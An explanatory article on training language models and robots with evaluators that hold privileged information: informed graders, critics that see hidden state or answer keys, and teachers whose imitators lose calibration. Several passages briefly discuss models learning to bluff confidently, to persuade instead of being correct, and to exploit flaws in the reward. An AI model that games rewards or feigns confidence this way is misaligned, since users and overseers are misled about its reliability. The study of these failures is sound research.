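# Training a model with an evaluator that knows the answer

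## How an evaluator can know more than the model it trains

In machine learning, privileged information is information that developers use to train a model but never show to the model. For example, a program that marks a language model's answers to maths problems usually has the correct answers, but the language model gets only the problems. Similarly, a robot that learns to walk in a simulator gets camera images, while the simulator keeps an exact record of every joint and every patch of ground. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of recent training methods, dates the theory of learning from a better-informed teacher to 2009.

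Developers give evaluators extra knowledge because it improves evaluation. In *Gained in Translation* (2026), judges (language models that score or compare responses) became more accurate when they had privileged information, and they less often ranked responses in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. But a well-informed evaluator does not guarantee a well-informed model, because the model still has to act on what it can see. Depending on how the evaluator's knowledge enters training, the model may learn a real skill or a habit of confident guessing.

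### Policies, rewards and hidden facts

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given what a model observes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses the example of a thermostat that observes the room's temperature and can switch the heater on or off. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it acts at random, but over many trials it becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned reward. For a language model, the observation is the prompt, the action is usually the whole response, and the reward is a single number for that response.

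The standard way to produce that drift is the policy gradient. The model writes some responses and the grader rewards them. The training program works out how small changes to the model's parameters would make each response more or less likely, then adjusts the parameters so that responses with high rewards become more likely and those with low rewards become less likely. Rewards are high or low relative to a baseline, such as the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. Using a baseline makes the adjustments less noisy without changing their average direction, which matters a good deal when most rewards are zeros and ones.

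Lambert's thermostat can read the one quantity that matters, but most policies can observe only part of what determines the outcome, a condition called partial observability. For example, a single camera image does not show how fast a robot is moving, as Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) point out in *To Distill or Decide?*, and one object may block the view of another.

Write o for what the policy observes, a for its action, and z for whatever the evaluator has on top of that. The reward may depend on z, so it is r(a, z). The policy may not. If two situations look the same to it and differ only in z, it has to give the same probabilities to the same actions in both. Its average reward when it observes o is therefore

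sum over all actions a of: (probability of a given o) × E[r(a, z) given o]

where E[r(a, z) given o] is the reward for action a averaged over the values of z that fit the observation, each weighted by how often it occurs in training. The actual value of z in any one case has dropped out. The best the policy can do is pick the action with the highest average, and an evaluator with perfect knowledge of every single case cannot lift it above that ceiling.

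*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) builds the same limit into its definition of the problem. An agent may use the hidden state freely during training, but the goal is still to find the best policy that acts only on its own history of observations and actions, because it will have only that history after training.

### Grader, critic and teacher

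A developer can introduce z into training in any of three places, and much of the later sections depends on which one they choose.

An evaluator acts as a grader when its extra knowledge enters training through the reward. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) turned roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents into questions, each with a source passage and a rubric of five to ten weighted criteria. The policy, a small Llama model, answered each question without the passage. A judge model with both the passage and the rubric gave points for each criterion, and the share of points earned became the reward. They liken their judge to "an examiner with an answer key". The policy receives only one number per response and never sees the passage.

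An evaluator's extra knowledge can also enter through a prediction of the reward. Many training programs use a second network, the critic, to estimate partway through a response how much reward the finished response will earn. This estimate is the baseline. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) trained a language model on Sudoku puzzles and gave its critic the completed grid. The critic's knowledge affects only the baseline that each reward is compared with, not the reward itself.

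The extra information can also enter training through behaviour that the policy copies. For navigation tasks, developers often build a teacher from a shortest-path algorithm with access to the full map, then train a policy that has only a camera to imitate it. In self-distillation, the equivalent for language models, the teacher is a copy of the same model with the worked solution added to its prompt. A teacher provides far more information than a grader because it gives a full set of probabilities at every step rather than one number at the end. Copying is therefore an efficient way to learn, but it is also the easiest way to pass on behaviour that makes sense only for someone who knows z.

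Cai and colleagues sort the practical methods of their field, mostly robotics and games, into teachers and critics. Informed graders hardly need their own category there, since a simulator's reward nearly always depends on its hidden state. They deserve one for language models, because someone has to decide what information the grader gets and what it rewards.

### A coin in one of two boxes

A toy example separates the effects. In each round, somebody puts a coin in one of two boxes, the left one 70% of the time and the right one 30%. The policy sees two closed boxes, which look the same every round, and has to name one. The evaluator can see which box holds the coin.

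Suppose a grader gives 1 point for naming the correct box and 0 for naming the wrong one. Naming "left" scores 0.7 on average and naming "right" scores 0.3. A policy that names "left" with probability p scores 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p on average, which is highest at p = 1. So the policy learns to name "left" every time, and it is correct in 70% of rounds. It has no reason to word its answers carefully, because "left" and "certainly left" score the same. "I don't know" scores 0, which is worse than naming the less likely box. This kind of scoring is common in the tests that developers compete on. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed ten influential evaluations and found only one that gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

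The fix is to have the policy give a probability along with the box, and to reward it with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which reporting one's true belief gets the highest score on average. The policy then learns to answer "left, 70% sure". It finds the coin no more often than before, and the grader has no new information, but the policy's answer now shows how uncertain it is when it sees only the closed boxes.

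Suppose we return to the plain 1-or-0 reward and add a critic, at a point in training when the policy names "left" 90% of the time. An ordinary critic, which sees only closed boxes, predicts an average reward of 0.66. When the policy names "left", its advantage is +0.34 if the coin is there and −0.66 if it isn't, for an average of +0.04. A critic that can see the coin predicts 0.9 when it is on the left and 0.1 when it is on the right. The advantages for "left" shrink to +0.1 and −0.1, but their average is still +0.04. The average push towards "left" is therefore the same but much less noisy, and the best policy is still to name "left" every time. Venkatraman and colleagues show that this holds generally, as long as the critic's extra information doesn't depend on the response being assessed.

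Copying a teacher produces a worse policy here than training with a grader that has the same knowledge. The teacher can see the coin, so it always names the correct box, which is the left one in 70% of rounds. The policy sees only identical closed boxes, so the closest it can come to matching the teacher is to choose randomly, naming "left" 70% of the time and "right" 30%. It is then correct with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, which is 58%.

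The same thing happens beyond the coin-and-boxes example. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves that a learner trained in the usual way to imitate such a teacher ends up with the teacher's behaviour averaged over everything the learner cannot see. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves the counterpart for language models and shows that the mismatch remaining after training equals the amount of information about z in the teacher's choices. For the coin, this is about 0.88 bits per round, which further imitation cannot reduce.

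The damage goes beyond the 12 lost percentage points. The teacher never hesitates because it has no reason to, so the policy never learns to hesitate. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* describes the result as equivalent to guessing the missing fact and then acting as if one had observed it. The essay's main concern is that if the developer forgets to supply some context, the model gives no sign that anything is missing.

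*PAST* (2026) describes a stranger case, in which the policy learns nothing from a teacher that always succeeds. The task is to write a string of zeros and ones, and a string passes if all its digits are the same. The untrained policy picks digits at random, so with ten digits it passes one time in 512. The teacher has a random digit that the policy cannot see, and repeats it ten times. The policy trains on its own attempts, and as far as it can tell, the teacher's digit at each position is equally likely to be a zero or a one. It therefore imitates the teacher best by continuing to pick at random. The teacher's method depends on the hidden digit, but the task doesn't require it, since ten zeros would always pass. A grader that rewarded passing strings could teach the policy to pass, because one attempt in 512 would be rewarded.

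Now suppose the policy can lift a lid before answering, for a penalty of 0.1. Looking and then naming the correct box earns 0.9, while naming "left" without looking earns 0.7 on average, so the 1-or-0 reward now teaches the policy to look, as it would with any penalty below 0.3. The teacher doesn't need to lift a lid, so a policy that copies it won't learn to. Song and colleagues list this inability to encourage information-gathering among the well-documented failures of copying a privileged teacher.

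### Absent facts and derivable facts

The coin's position is not in the policy's input, but a lot of other privileged information can be derived from the input. The completed Sudoku grid that Venkatraman and colleagues gave their critic follows from the clues printed in the puzzle, and the answer to a well-posed maths problem follows from the problem. The policy lacks these facts only because it has not worked them out. We call a fact absent if the input does not determine it, and derivable if it does.

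When a fact is derivable, only one value of z in the formula fits the observation, so there is nothing to average over and the ceiling is full marks. A policy that can't yet derive the fact will behave much as it would in front of closed boxes. Training can change that, because responses that reason their way to the correct answer get more reward than responses that don't, which makes that kind of reasoning more common. When the fact is absent, there is no such reasoning to reinforce, so the policy can at most learn to make the best bet, or to find out the fact if the setup allows it.

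Even when a fact can be derived, the policy has to succeed sometimes before reward can improve it. Venkatraman and colleagues found that the model they had used for their other experiments got no training signal on a set of formal mathematics problems, so they had to switch to a different model.

Copying a person does not avoid this difficulty. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* describes a person and a model who have the same information and a calculator that carries a small penalty for each use. If the person is better at mental arithmetic, a model that copies the person will use the calculator too rarely. It makes this mistake despite having all the person's information, because it has learned to rely on its own arithmetic as much as the person could.

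It can be hard to tell whether information is absent or derivable. A robot's speed is absent from one image but derivable from several in a row, which is why policies for video games commonly take the last few frames as input. Song and colleagues tested whether recent images determine the hidden state in three simulated walking tasks by training networks to predict it. The networks kept making errors, especially in the first moments of an episode. This suggests that some of the state was absent, but Song and colleagues grant that the networks may have failed to learn something the images did contain. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) raises the same question about language models that answer from a supplied document, where either the document lacks the information or the model fails to use it. If a model describing a photograph omits a number plate, the plate may have been hidden behind a tree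 (absent) or in plain view (derivable), but a grader with a complete description of the scene would mark either omission the same way.

The definition of "derivable" needs a small extension to cover questions of general knowledge. The question "who wrote this novel?" doesn't contain the novelist's name, but the model may have learned it in earlier training. If the model can retrieve the name, the answer counts as derivable here. Bhattarai and colleagues probably used some questions whose answers were derivable and some whose answers were not. A model with broad training can reconstruct much of what a technical passage explains, but not, say, a reading from one particular instrument. Their trained model scored 71.7% of the available points on questions it had not seen before, and it also improved on four reasoning tests unrelated to the documents. They expected habits such as precision and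 step-by-step justification to carry over, rather than facts, and the gains on unrelated tests fit that expectation.

A right-or-wrong grader rewards a correct answer whether the model derived it or guessed it. One training run can therefore teach the model to work carefully on questions where doing so earns more reward and to bluff on the rest, and the reward gives the model no incentive to tell the reader which it is doing.

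In many real settings, though, the overseer knows less than the model and can reward only what looks correct. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) argues that this is true of model judges that lack a reference answer. A model trained this way may get more reward by becoming persuasive than by becoming right.

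## Critics that see a simulator's hidden state or a puzzle's solution

A physics simulator computes where every object is before it draws a simulated robot's camera image. In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) gave the critic the simulator's full state but gave the policy only images, because a real robot would have nothing else. The critic is used only during training, so the trained robot can act without access to the full state. Giving the critic this extra input improved performance on a range of simulated tasks. When they also varied the simulation at random during training, the policies could pick, push and move a block on a real robot without any real-world training data.

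This method, called asymmetric actor-critic ("actor" is another word for the policy), has since become a standard tool. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) credits it with contributing to several well-known successes, including systems that control the plasma in a fusion reactor, race drones and drive in the video game Gran Turismo.

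Giving privileged information to a critic is fairly safe, and there is a short proof of why. However, the original method doesn't always meet the proof's conditions.

### What a critic's predictions do

The critic in the coin game made one prediction per round, but in longer tasks a critic makes a new prediction at every step. Suppose a robot earns 1 for delivering a cup and 0 otherwise. The critic might predict 0.5 at the start, 0.6 once the robot reaches the table, and 0.2 after it knocks the cup over. Each action's baseline is the prediction just before it. If the robot then rights the cup and delivers it, its first actions get an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and righting the cup gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so training reinforces righting the cup more strongly. The same method applies to a language model, where each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action.

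Many training programs also use the predictions in a second way, called bootstrapping, in which the critic's next prediction replaces the final reward. The advantage of an action is then any reward that arrives at that step, plus the prediction after the action, minus the prediction before it. Knocking the cup over has an advantage of 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, whatever happens later. This makes advantages less noisy, because luck in the rest of the episode no longer counts, but errors in the predictions now affect what the policy learns. A setting called λ controls the balance. At λ = 1 the program uses only the reward that the policy earned, and at lower values it relies more on the critic.

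### Why a baseline may depend on hidden facts

At λ = 1 the critic supplies only the baseline, and the proof for that case is short. The history h is everything the policy has observed and done so far, and π(a given h) is the probability that it takes action a. After each action, the program moves the model's parameters along ∇ log π(a given h), the direction that most increases the logarithm of that probability, scaled by the advantage. A baseline b(h, z) that uses the hidden fact z therefore adds −b(h, z) × ∇ log π(a given h) to the update.

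To find the average of this term, hold h and z fixed. If z carries no information about the coming action beyond what h already does, the actions still occur with probabilities π(a given h), and the average is

−b(h, z) × sum over all actions a of: π(a given h) × ∇ log π(a given h)

The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so each term in the sum is ∇π(a given h). These terms add up to the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1. The baseline's average contribution is therefore zero for any value of b, even a badly wrong one.

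Suppose the policy in the coin game names "left" with probability p. Naming "left" pushes p up by an amount proportional to 1/p, and naming "right" pushes it down by an amount proportional to 1/(1 − p). Weighted by how often each happens, the pushes cancel, because p/p − (1 − p)/(1 − p) = 0. A critic that sees the coin is on the left multiplies both pushes by 0.9, so they still average zero.

The step that could fail is the assumption that z is independent of the current action given the history h. The policy chooses based on h alone, so once h is fixed, its choice is independent of anything hidden that was already settled, including the coin's position. If the policy could see the coin, the critic's h would also have to include what the policy saw.

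The condition rules out information that the action helped to produce. Venkatraman and colleagues list later tokens of the same response, its actual reward, and any later feedback on it. Suppose the coin critic is given the finished round, including the box the policy named. It will predict 1 whenever the policy is right and 0 whenever it is wrong. Every advantage is then 1 − 1 or 0 − 0, which is zero either way, so the policy learns nothing.

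Some violations of the rule are harmless. GRPO, a popular method for training language models, has no critic. It samples several responses to each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. This breaks the rule because the average includes the reward of the response being assessed. But with K responses, the only effect is to make every advantage (K − 1)/K times what it would be if the average left that response out.

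Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) prove in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* that a critic can use any signal that depends on the simulator's state, not just the whole state. The signal can even be the action that a fully informed expert would take. A policy that copied this expert would have the problem described earlier for the coin teacher, but a critic can use the expert's action to improve its predictions without changing the policy's goal.

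Extra information that is harmless in theory isn't always useful to a critic, and in practice it can hinder learning. Ebi and colleagues built an environment with five hidden quantities, in which the policy saw the first two and the reward depended almost entirely on the fourth and fifth. They scored each method by its total reward in tests throughout training. An ordinary critic reached 106,000. A critic that also got the irrelevant third quantity reached 108,000, one that got the fourth and fifth reached 123,000, and one that got all five reached 119,000. Ten runs of the same method typically differed by around 17,000, so the smaller gaps mean little. Still, the full state showed no advantage over the relevant part alone, and on a card-matching task the critic with the full state seemed to have trouble learning at all.

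### Critics that see the state but not the history

Pinto and colleagues gave their critic the state instead of the policy's observations. Baisero and Amato (2022), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, show that this can fail badly. The state determines how the environment will behave, but the policy's behaviour depends on its past observations, which the state may not record.

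In the version of the coin game with a 0.1 penalty for lifting a lid, each round can have two moves. The policy first lifts a lid or waits, and then names a box. It names the correct box if it has looked and "left" if it hasn't. When the coin is on the right, it earns 1 for its answer if it looked and 0 if it didn't. The state is only the coin's position, which is the same in both cases, so a critic that sees only the state must make the same prediction for both.

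If the program bootstraps from this critic, the advantage of lifting a lid is −0.1, plus the prediction afterwards, minus the prediction before. Lifting a lid doesn't move the coin, so the predictions cancel, leaving −0.1. Waiting has an advantage of 0, so training pushes the policy away from looking in every round, although looking would raise its average reward from 0.7 to 0.9.

At λ = 1, the same critic would not cause this problem. The coin's position doesn't depend on the current action, so a baseline can use it without adding bias, and the rewards would reflect the benefit of looking. The bias arises when the critic's predictions replace those rewards.

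Baisero and Amato fix the problem by giving the critic the history as well as the state. When the coin is on the right, this critic predicts 1 after a look and 0 after a wait, so looking is better by 0.9 after the penalty. When the coin is on the left, the critic predicts 1 either way, so looking is worse by 0.1. Averaged over rounds, looking is better by 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.2, which is the true difference.

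Their general proof uses two histories that leave an agent with the same beliefs about the state but lead it to act differently. The two histories have different values, but a state-only critic gives both the same prediction on average, so it must be wrong about at least one. They also show that "the value of a state" is usually not well defined. It would have to be an average over every history, of any length, that might have led to that state, and there is no fixed distribution to average over. A critic trained towards it therefore has a target that keeps changing. In their view, Pinto and colleagues didn't have this problem because their camera images showed the whole workspace unobstructed, so image and state held the same information.

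The experiments covered eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs of each method. One was Heaven-Hell, in which the agent comes to a fork with heaven on one side and hell on the other, and can find out which is which only by visiting a priest first. The state-only critic was competitive on one task. On the rest, its policies failed, slowly converged to mediocre behaviour or, in one case, improved and then collapsed. Of the five methods, only the critic with history and state solved either version of Heaven-Hell. At the fork, it predicted more reward for an agent that had seen the priest than for one that hadn't. A policy needs that difference to learn that visiting the priest is worthwhile.

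An ordinary critic, which sees only the history, is also unbiased, and it also failed at Heaven-Hell. Baisero and Amato suggest that the state helps by serving as a ready-made summary. An ordinary critic has to learn to infer where things probably are from a long string of observations, and having the state removes much of that work. They conjecture that a random state drawn from the agent's correct beliefs would work just as well as the true one. This can't be the whole explanation, because seeing the real coin also removes luck from the advantages, and seeing a randomly drawn coin wouldn't.

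Lambrechts and colleagues study the same question with convergence bounds, which limit how far a policy can be from the best one after a given amount of training. Their policies have a limited memory, such as the last few observations, so two histories with different implications can produce the same memory, a problem called aliasing. When the critic sees only the memory, the bound contains extra error terms that grow with the gap between what the full history implies about the state and what the memory implies. These terms disappear if the critic also sees the state. Both kinds of critic have the same best policies in theory, so any gain is in speed. The result applies to linear critics, which are far simpler than the networks in use, and it compares guarantees, not measured speeds. Cai and colleagues wanted guarantees on how many samples and how much computation learning takes. They found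 the plain method inefficient and had to add a step in which the program learns explicit beliefs about the state and weights the critic's values by them.

A critic that is given the history usually needs its own recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step) to process it. Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026) avoid this extra network in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* by giving the critic the policy's own memory along with the state. They prove that the critic loses nothing by this, because the policy acts only through its memory and the state governs everything else, so the two together determine the probabilities of everything that follows.

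The new critic was tested on a chase between two simulated drones. The pursuer had ten seconds to get within 20 centimetres of the other drone, using a small camera image, while its critic also got the exact motion of both. Over 20 runs, the new critic led to faster learning than one with its own recurrent network, and to final results at least as good. But the state-only critic did just as well in an open arena, and only marginally worse in an arena with a wall that could hide the target. The bias seems to be severe when an agent has to seek out information, as in Heaven-Hell, and slight when the information mostly comes into view by itself.

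Louette and colleagues also tested a critic that received the state, the current image and the previous action, but the policies trained with it never learned the task. They interpret this as evidence that memory matters. That seems doubtful, because the state-only critic received less information and did fine. It is more likely that this particular network was hard to train.

### Critics that have the answer to a language model's question

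For a language model, the critic is usually a copy of the model that predicts the reward instead of the next token. It reads the prompt and the response so far, so it has the full history, and developers can add an answer key without the problems of a critic that sees only the state.

Few developers were using critics by then. After GRPO worked well for DeepSeek's R1 model, the open-source community largely dropped critics because it considered them complicated and unreliable and thought they used too much memory. But GRPO needs several responses to each prompt, and it gives every token in a response the same advantage, whether the step it belongs to is good or bad. A critic that predicts well can judge each step from a single response. In 2026 several groups tried to improve critics' predictions with privileged information.

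Venkatraman and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on three kinds of task. For computer-generated reasoning puzzles, the critic received the correct answer. For Sudoku, where the model filled in one cell per turn, the critic received the completed grid. The third task was to predict a program's output from its input, or to find an input that would produce a given output. For this task, the critic received three other responses that the model had written to the same problem, with their rewards, but no answer key. The model wrote those responses independently of the one being assessed, so they meet the condition for a baseline.

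The informed critic led to higher reward than an uninformed one in every setting, and it also beat GRPO wherever the two were compared. The smallest gain was on the reasoning puzzles, when the model wrote eight responses to each. The largest was in Sudoku, where an uninformed critic has to more or less solve the puzzle itself to judge a move.

The critic's predictions were scored by explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of the prediction errors to the variance of the rewards. Perfect predictions score 1, and a critic that always predicts the same number scores 0. Privileged information raised reward most in the settings where it raised explained variance most. But each setting had only two or three runs, and the rewards come from the training tasks rather than from new problems.

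Gains on the training problems may not carry over to new ones. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) first trained a small model on just 1,460 maths problems, all within its reach from the start. They tracked its accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems outside the training data. Giving the critic the reference answers improved its predictions and made the training reward rise faster and more steadily. Accuracy on AIME also rose faster, but it peaked earlier and then began to decline. With so few problems, a policy can gain reward by fitting those particular problems, and a better critic speeds that up too.

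The drawback didn't show up when Qi and colleagues moved to about 40,300 problems. The informed critic sped up training and improved AIME accuracy. Official solutions also helped a little, although only about 7,300 of the problems had one. In a third experiment, a judge model scored open-ended responses against a rubric. Showing the critic the rubric improved its predictions but not the policy.

Qi and colleagues point out that a reference answer in mathematics can be derived from the problem, so a perfect critic would make the same predictions with or without it. Real critics are limited, and having the answer saves them from solving the problem before judging an attempt at it.

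*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared critics with and without access to the reference answer and a worked solution while training a three-billion-parameter model on 10,000 maths problems. After the first hundred training steps, the informed critic explained 0.97 of the variance in reward at the last token of a response, compared with 0.53 for the uninformed one. But the two policies' average scores on five maths benchmarks ended up within 0.3 percentage points of each other. On held-out problems from the training source, their scores differed by at most 0.9 points at every batch size from 16 to 4,096 responses.

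A likely reason is that the better predictions came too late in the response. Near the start, when the model is choosing an approach, the two critics predicted about equally well. Knowing that the answer is 42 does little to help a critic predict whether a solution with only two lines written will reach it. Near the end, the informed critic can compare the answer with what the model has written, but by then the model has few choices left to improve. In Sudoku, the critic can check each filled cell against the solved grid straight away, while the model still has moves to choose.

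Wei and colleagues found much larger differences between having a critic and having none. For a model that carries out tasks in a computer terminal, critics with access to the hidden tests beat GRPO by up to 5.9 points when each update used 128 or 512 attempts. At 2,048 attempts, the methods did equally well. One run with a critic took 91 GPU-hours to match a GRPO run that took 342. They didn't run an uninformed critic on these tasks, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from the hidden tests.

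### Faster learning of whatever the reward pays for

At λ = 1, an informed critic doesn't change the average update, so it doesn't change the policy that training moves toward. Self-distillation doesn't have this property, because it gives the policy a new target to match. A good critic makes the policy learn to bluff sooner if the grader only marks answers right or wrong, and to give honest probabilities sooner if the grader uses a proper scoring rule. This claim rests on the proof, because none of the language-model experiments measured guessing or hedging.

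Training programs often use settings the proof doesn't cover, because a little bootstrapping can improve results. Venkatraman and colleagues kept λ at 1 in their main experiments, but in a side test they lowered it to 0.999888 and got clearly higher rewards with both informed and uninformed critics. Over a response of 8,192 tokens, even this small reduction cuts the weight of the real reward at the first token to about 40%.

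Wei and colleagues sum up the trade-off in two numbers. Alignment says how closely the average update points in the right direction, with 1 as a perfect match, and the noise scale says how much single updates scatter around that average. For a batch of B responses, the expected match between one update and the right direction is roughly

alignment / √(1 + noise scale / B)

Suppose a bootstrapped critic has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 100, while a method without a critic has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 1,000. With 100 responses per update, the critic scores 0.57 and the other method 0.30. With 10,000, the critic scores 0.80 and the other method 0.95, because a larger batch averages out noise but not systematic error. The paper's maths results followed this pattern. Critics outperformed GRPO with the smallest batches, but from 1,024 responses upwards GRPO outperformed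 the heavily bootstrapped critic and matched the lightly bootstrapped ones.

A critic could also affect guessing through bootstrapping. If it overrates partial responses that sound confident, its inflated predictions are used in place of reward, and the policy is reinforced for sounding confident even if the grader never rewards it. A reference answer should make this less likely towards the end of a response, where the critic can compare what the model wrote with the answer. It would help less at the start, where the answer barely improved the critic's predictions in the experiment by Wei and colleagues.

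Qi and colleagues found that a standard critic, trained on rewards of 0 and 1, sometimes predicted values well outside that range. With λ at 0.99, these predictions made training unstable, and restricting them to the possible range fixed the problem. They also found that explained variance could be misleading. When they trained the critic on bootstrapped targets, its explained variance against those targets rose to nearly 1 while the policy's training remained unstable. The targets consisted largely of the critic's own earlier predictions, which are easy to predict.

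Even without bootstrapping, a poor critic makes updates noisier. Venkatraman and colleagues found that their uninformed critic did worse in Sudoku than GRPO's group average. They suspect that the critic's bad early predictions held the policy back and that the delay compounded. Starting from the group average and shifting weight to the critic as it improved recovered much of the lost performance, but not all.

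Learning speed can also determine what a policy ends up doing, because developers stop training at some point. In Heaven-Hell, the best policy visits the priest before choosing a path, whichever unbiased critic the developer picks. In the training it got, the agent learned to do this with the critic that also saw where heaven was, but not with the ordinary critic.

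## Imitating a teacher who knows more than the learner

A teacher's hidden information changes the goal of training, unlike a critic's, because the policy is trained to match the teacher instead of to earn reward. Weihs and colleagues coined the term "imitation gap" for the resulting drop in performance. The gap was 12 percentage points in the coin game, and it can be much larger when a task takes many steps or requires the learner to find information.

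### A corridor with the goal at one end

Weihs and colleagues explain the gap with an example called 1D-Lighthouse, a corridor of cells numbered from −N to N. The learner starts in the middle and moves one cell left or right at each step. The goal is equally likely to be at either end. The teacher sees the goal and walks straight to it. The learner sees only the cells within i steps of its position, but it remembers everything it has seen and done.

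Take N = 4 and i = 1. As long as the learner has stayed between cells −2 and 2, it has seen neither end. In half of the training cases the goal is on the right and the teacher's instruction is "right", and in the other half it is "left". The learner's input is the same in both. Imitation training usually minimises the cross-entropy, which charges the learner the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the teacher's move. If the learner gives "right" a probability of p, its average charge is

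−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

This average loss is lowest at p = ½, where it is 0.69. A learner that went right 99% of the time would have an average loss of 2.31, because in half of the cases it would give the teacher's move a probability of only 1%. The same calculation applies in every cell until the learner can see an end, so the trained learner in effect tosses a fair coin at each step. When it reaches cell 3 or −3, it can see whether the goal is at that end, so it knows where the goal is and from then on moves exactly as the teacher would.

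The best policy given what the learner can see is to pick a direction and keep walking until it sees an end. If it goes right, it reaches cell 3 and then either takes one more step or walks back to the far end, for a total of 4 or 10 steps and an average of 7. The imitator wanders for an average of 9 steps before it sees an end and then needs 1 or 7 more, for an average of 13. In general, the best policy takes (N − i) + N steps on average and the imitator takes (N − i)² + N. With N = 20 and i = 1, the best policy takes 39 steps and the imitator takes 381.

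Weihs and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version and varied how far the teacher could see. For each combination of teacher and learner, they trained 25 policies and ran each on 200 episodes. Learners did about as well as their range of vision allowed when the teacher saw exactly as far as they did, but far worse when it saw even slightly further. However, the largest differences in range did not consistently produce the worst results.

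Whether the learner keeps tossing a coin depends on how the developer collects the training examples. Weihs and colleagues assume that the learner gets instructions in every cell, with the goal equally often on either side. If the learner instead trains only on recordings of the teacher, it sees the teacher in cell 1 only on the way to the right-hand end. A learner that copies these recordings makes one random choice in the middle and then keeps going in that direction, as the teacher did. Half of the time it reaches the end that has no goal. This never happens in the recordings, so its training doesn't determine what it does next.

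### When the teacher never needs to look

In the two-box game, lifting a lid leads to a score of 0.9 after a 0.1 penalty, but the imitator never lifts one and scores 0.58. More teaching wouldn't help, because until a lid is lifted, the teacher always advises the learner to name a box. If the learner happened to lift a lid, the teacher would name the correct box and the learner could learn to go by what it saw.

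*Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) uses a similar puzzle called TigerDoor, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Choosing the correct door gives a reward of 1, and listening for the tiger subtracts 0.1. The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, so the imitator averages 0.5, while a policy that listens first would average 0.9.

The imitator loses more when the stakes are higher. In the version in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024), the reward is 10 for finding gold, −100 for meeting the tiger and −1 for listening. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, the imitator averages −45, while a policy that listens first gets 9. The paper also includes a more everyday example, a robot that learns from people how to pick fruit. People judge ripeness partly by touch, but the robot has only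 a camera. When it is unsure about a fruit, it should turn it round and inspect the other side, but people never demonstrated this because they didn't need to do it themselves.

An easy partial fix for some imitators is to always take the most probable action. In the coin game, this turns "left 70% of the time" into "left every time" and recovers the 12 points. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) uses the same idea to define a ceiling on how often a learner can match its teacher, which is 70% in the coin game. The ceiling depends only on how much the teacher's actions vary among cases that look alike to the learner, and a developer can estimate it by comparing such cases.

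But a learner that matches the teacher as often as possible may not earn the most reward. Li and colleagues show this with a variant of TigerDoor that has no listening and gives a reward of 2 for a correct "left" but only 1 for a correct "right". The teacher still chooses each door half of the time, so the learner does too and averages 0.75, whereas always choosing left would average 1. The teacher's choices don't reflect the difference in reward, so the learner can't discover it by imitating them.

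### Language models that copy better-informed people

Developers usually begin turning a raw language model into an assistant with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example responses. When people write the responses, the model is imitating a teacher who may know more than it does. Leo Gao made the argument in 2021 in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* ("behavior cloning" is the simplest form of imitation, training on recorded examples).

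Imagine a support worker who has a customer's file open and writes that the parcel left the depot on Tuesday. A model that trains on the message without the file can't learn which day to name, but it can learn that such messages name a day and don't hedge. The probability it learns to give a response is

sum over all z of: (probability of z given the prompt) × (probability that someone who knows z writes the response)

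Sampling from this sum is the same as drawing a value of z from the model's prior expectations and then writing as if that value were known. The model behaves like the corridor learner trained on recordings, which guesses once and then proceeds with full confidence.

Gao points out that the model will also ask questions at the same rate as the people it copies, so it asks too rarely if they know more than it does. When the model knows more than they do, it gathers information it doesn't need, discards it and gives an answer as poor as theirs. Gao considers this less dangerous, but it wastes effort and can make developers underestimate the model. Both errors can occur in one model, on different subjects. Differences in reasoning ability can also cause errors in either direction. In Gao's calculator example, a model that is better than its demonstrators at mental arithmetic uses the calculator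 too often.

Gao argues that more capable models would still have this problem, because nothing in the imitation objective favours calibration. Reward does favour it, since an agent that is too confident or too hesitant receives less reward. This is true of actions such as asking a question or lifting a lid, but it applies to what the model says about its own certainty only if the grader scores that too. Gao also worried that a model may exploit flaws in the reward. Developers often limit this with a penalty for drifting from the imitation-trained model, but that penalises a correction to the model's confidence as much as any other change.

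John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument about factual knowledge in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, his example was a training question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo". If the model already has this fact from its earlier training, it learns to report what it knows. If it doesn't, it learns to produce an answer whether it knows one or not. Conversely, an example that answers "I don't know" can teach the model to withhold a fact it does know. The people who write the examples can't easily avoid either problem, because they don't know what the model knows. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to make things up more often, for the same reason. He proposed using imitation to teach the model how to express doubt or challenge a premise, and reward to teach it when to do so.

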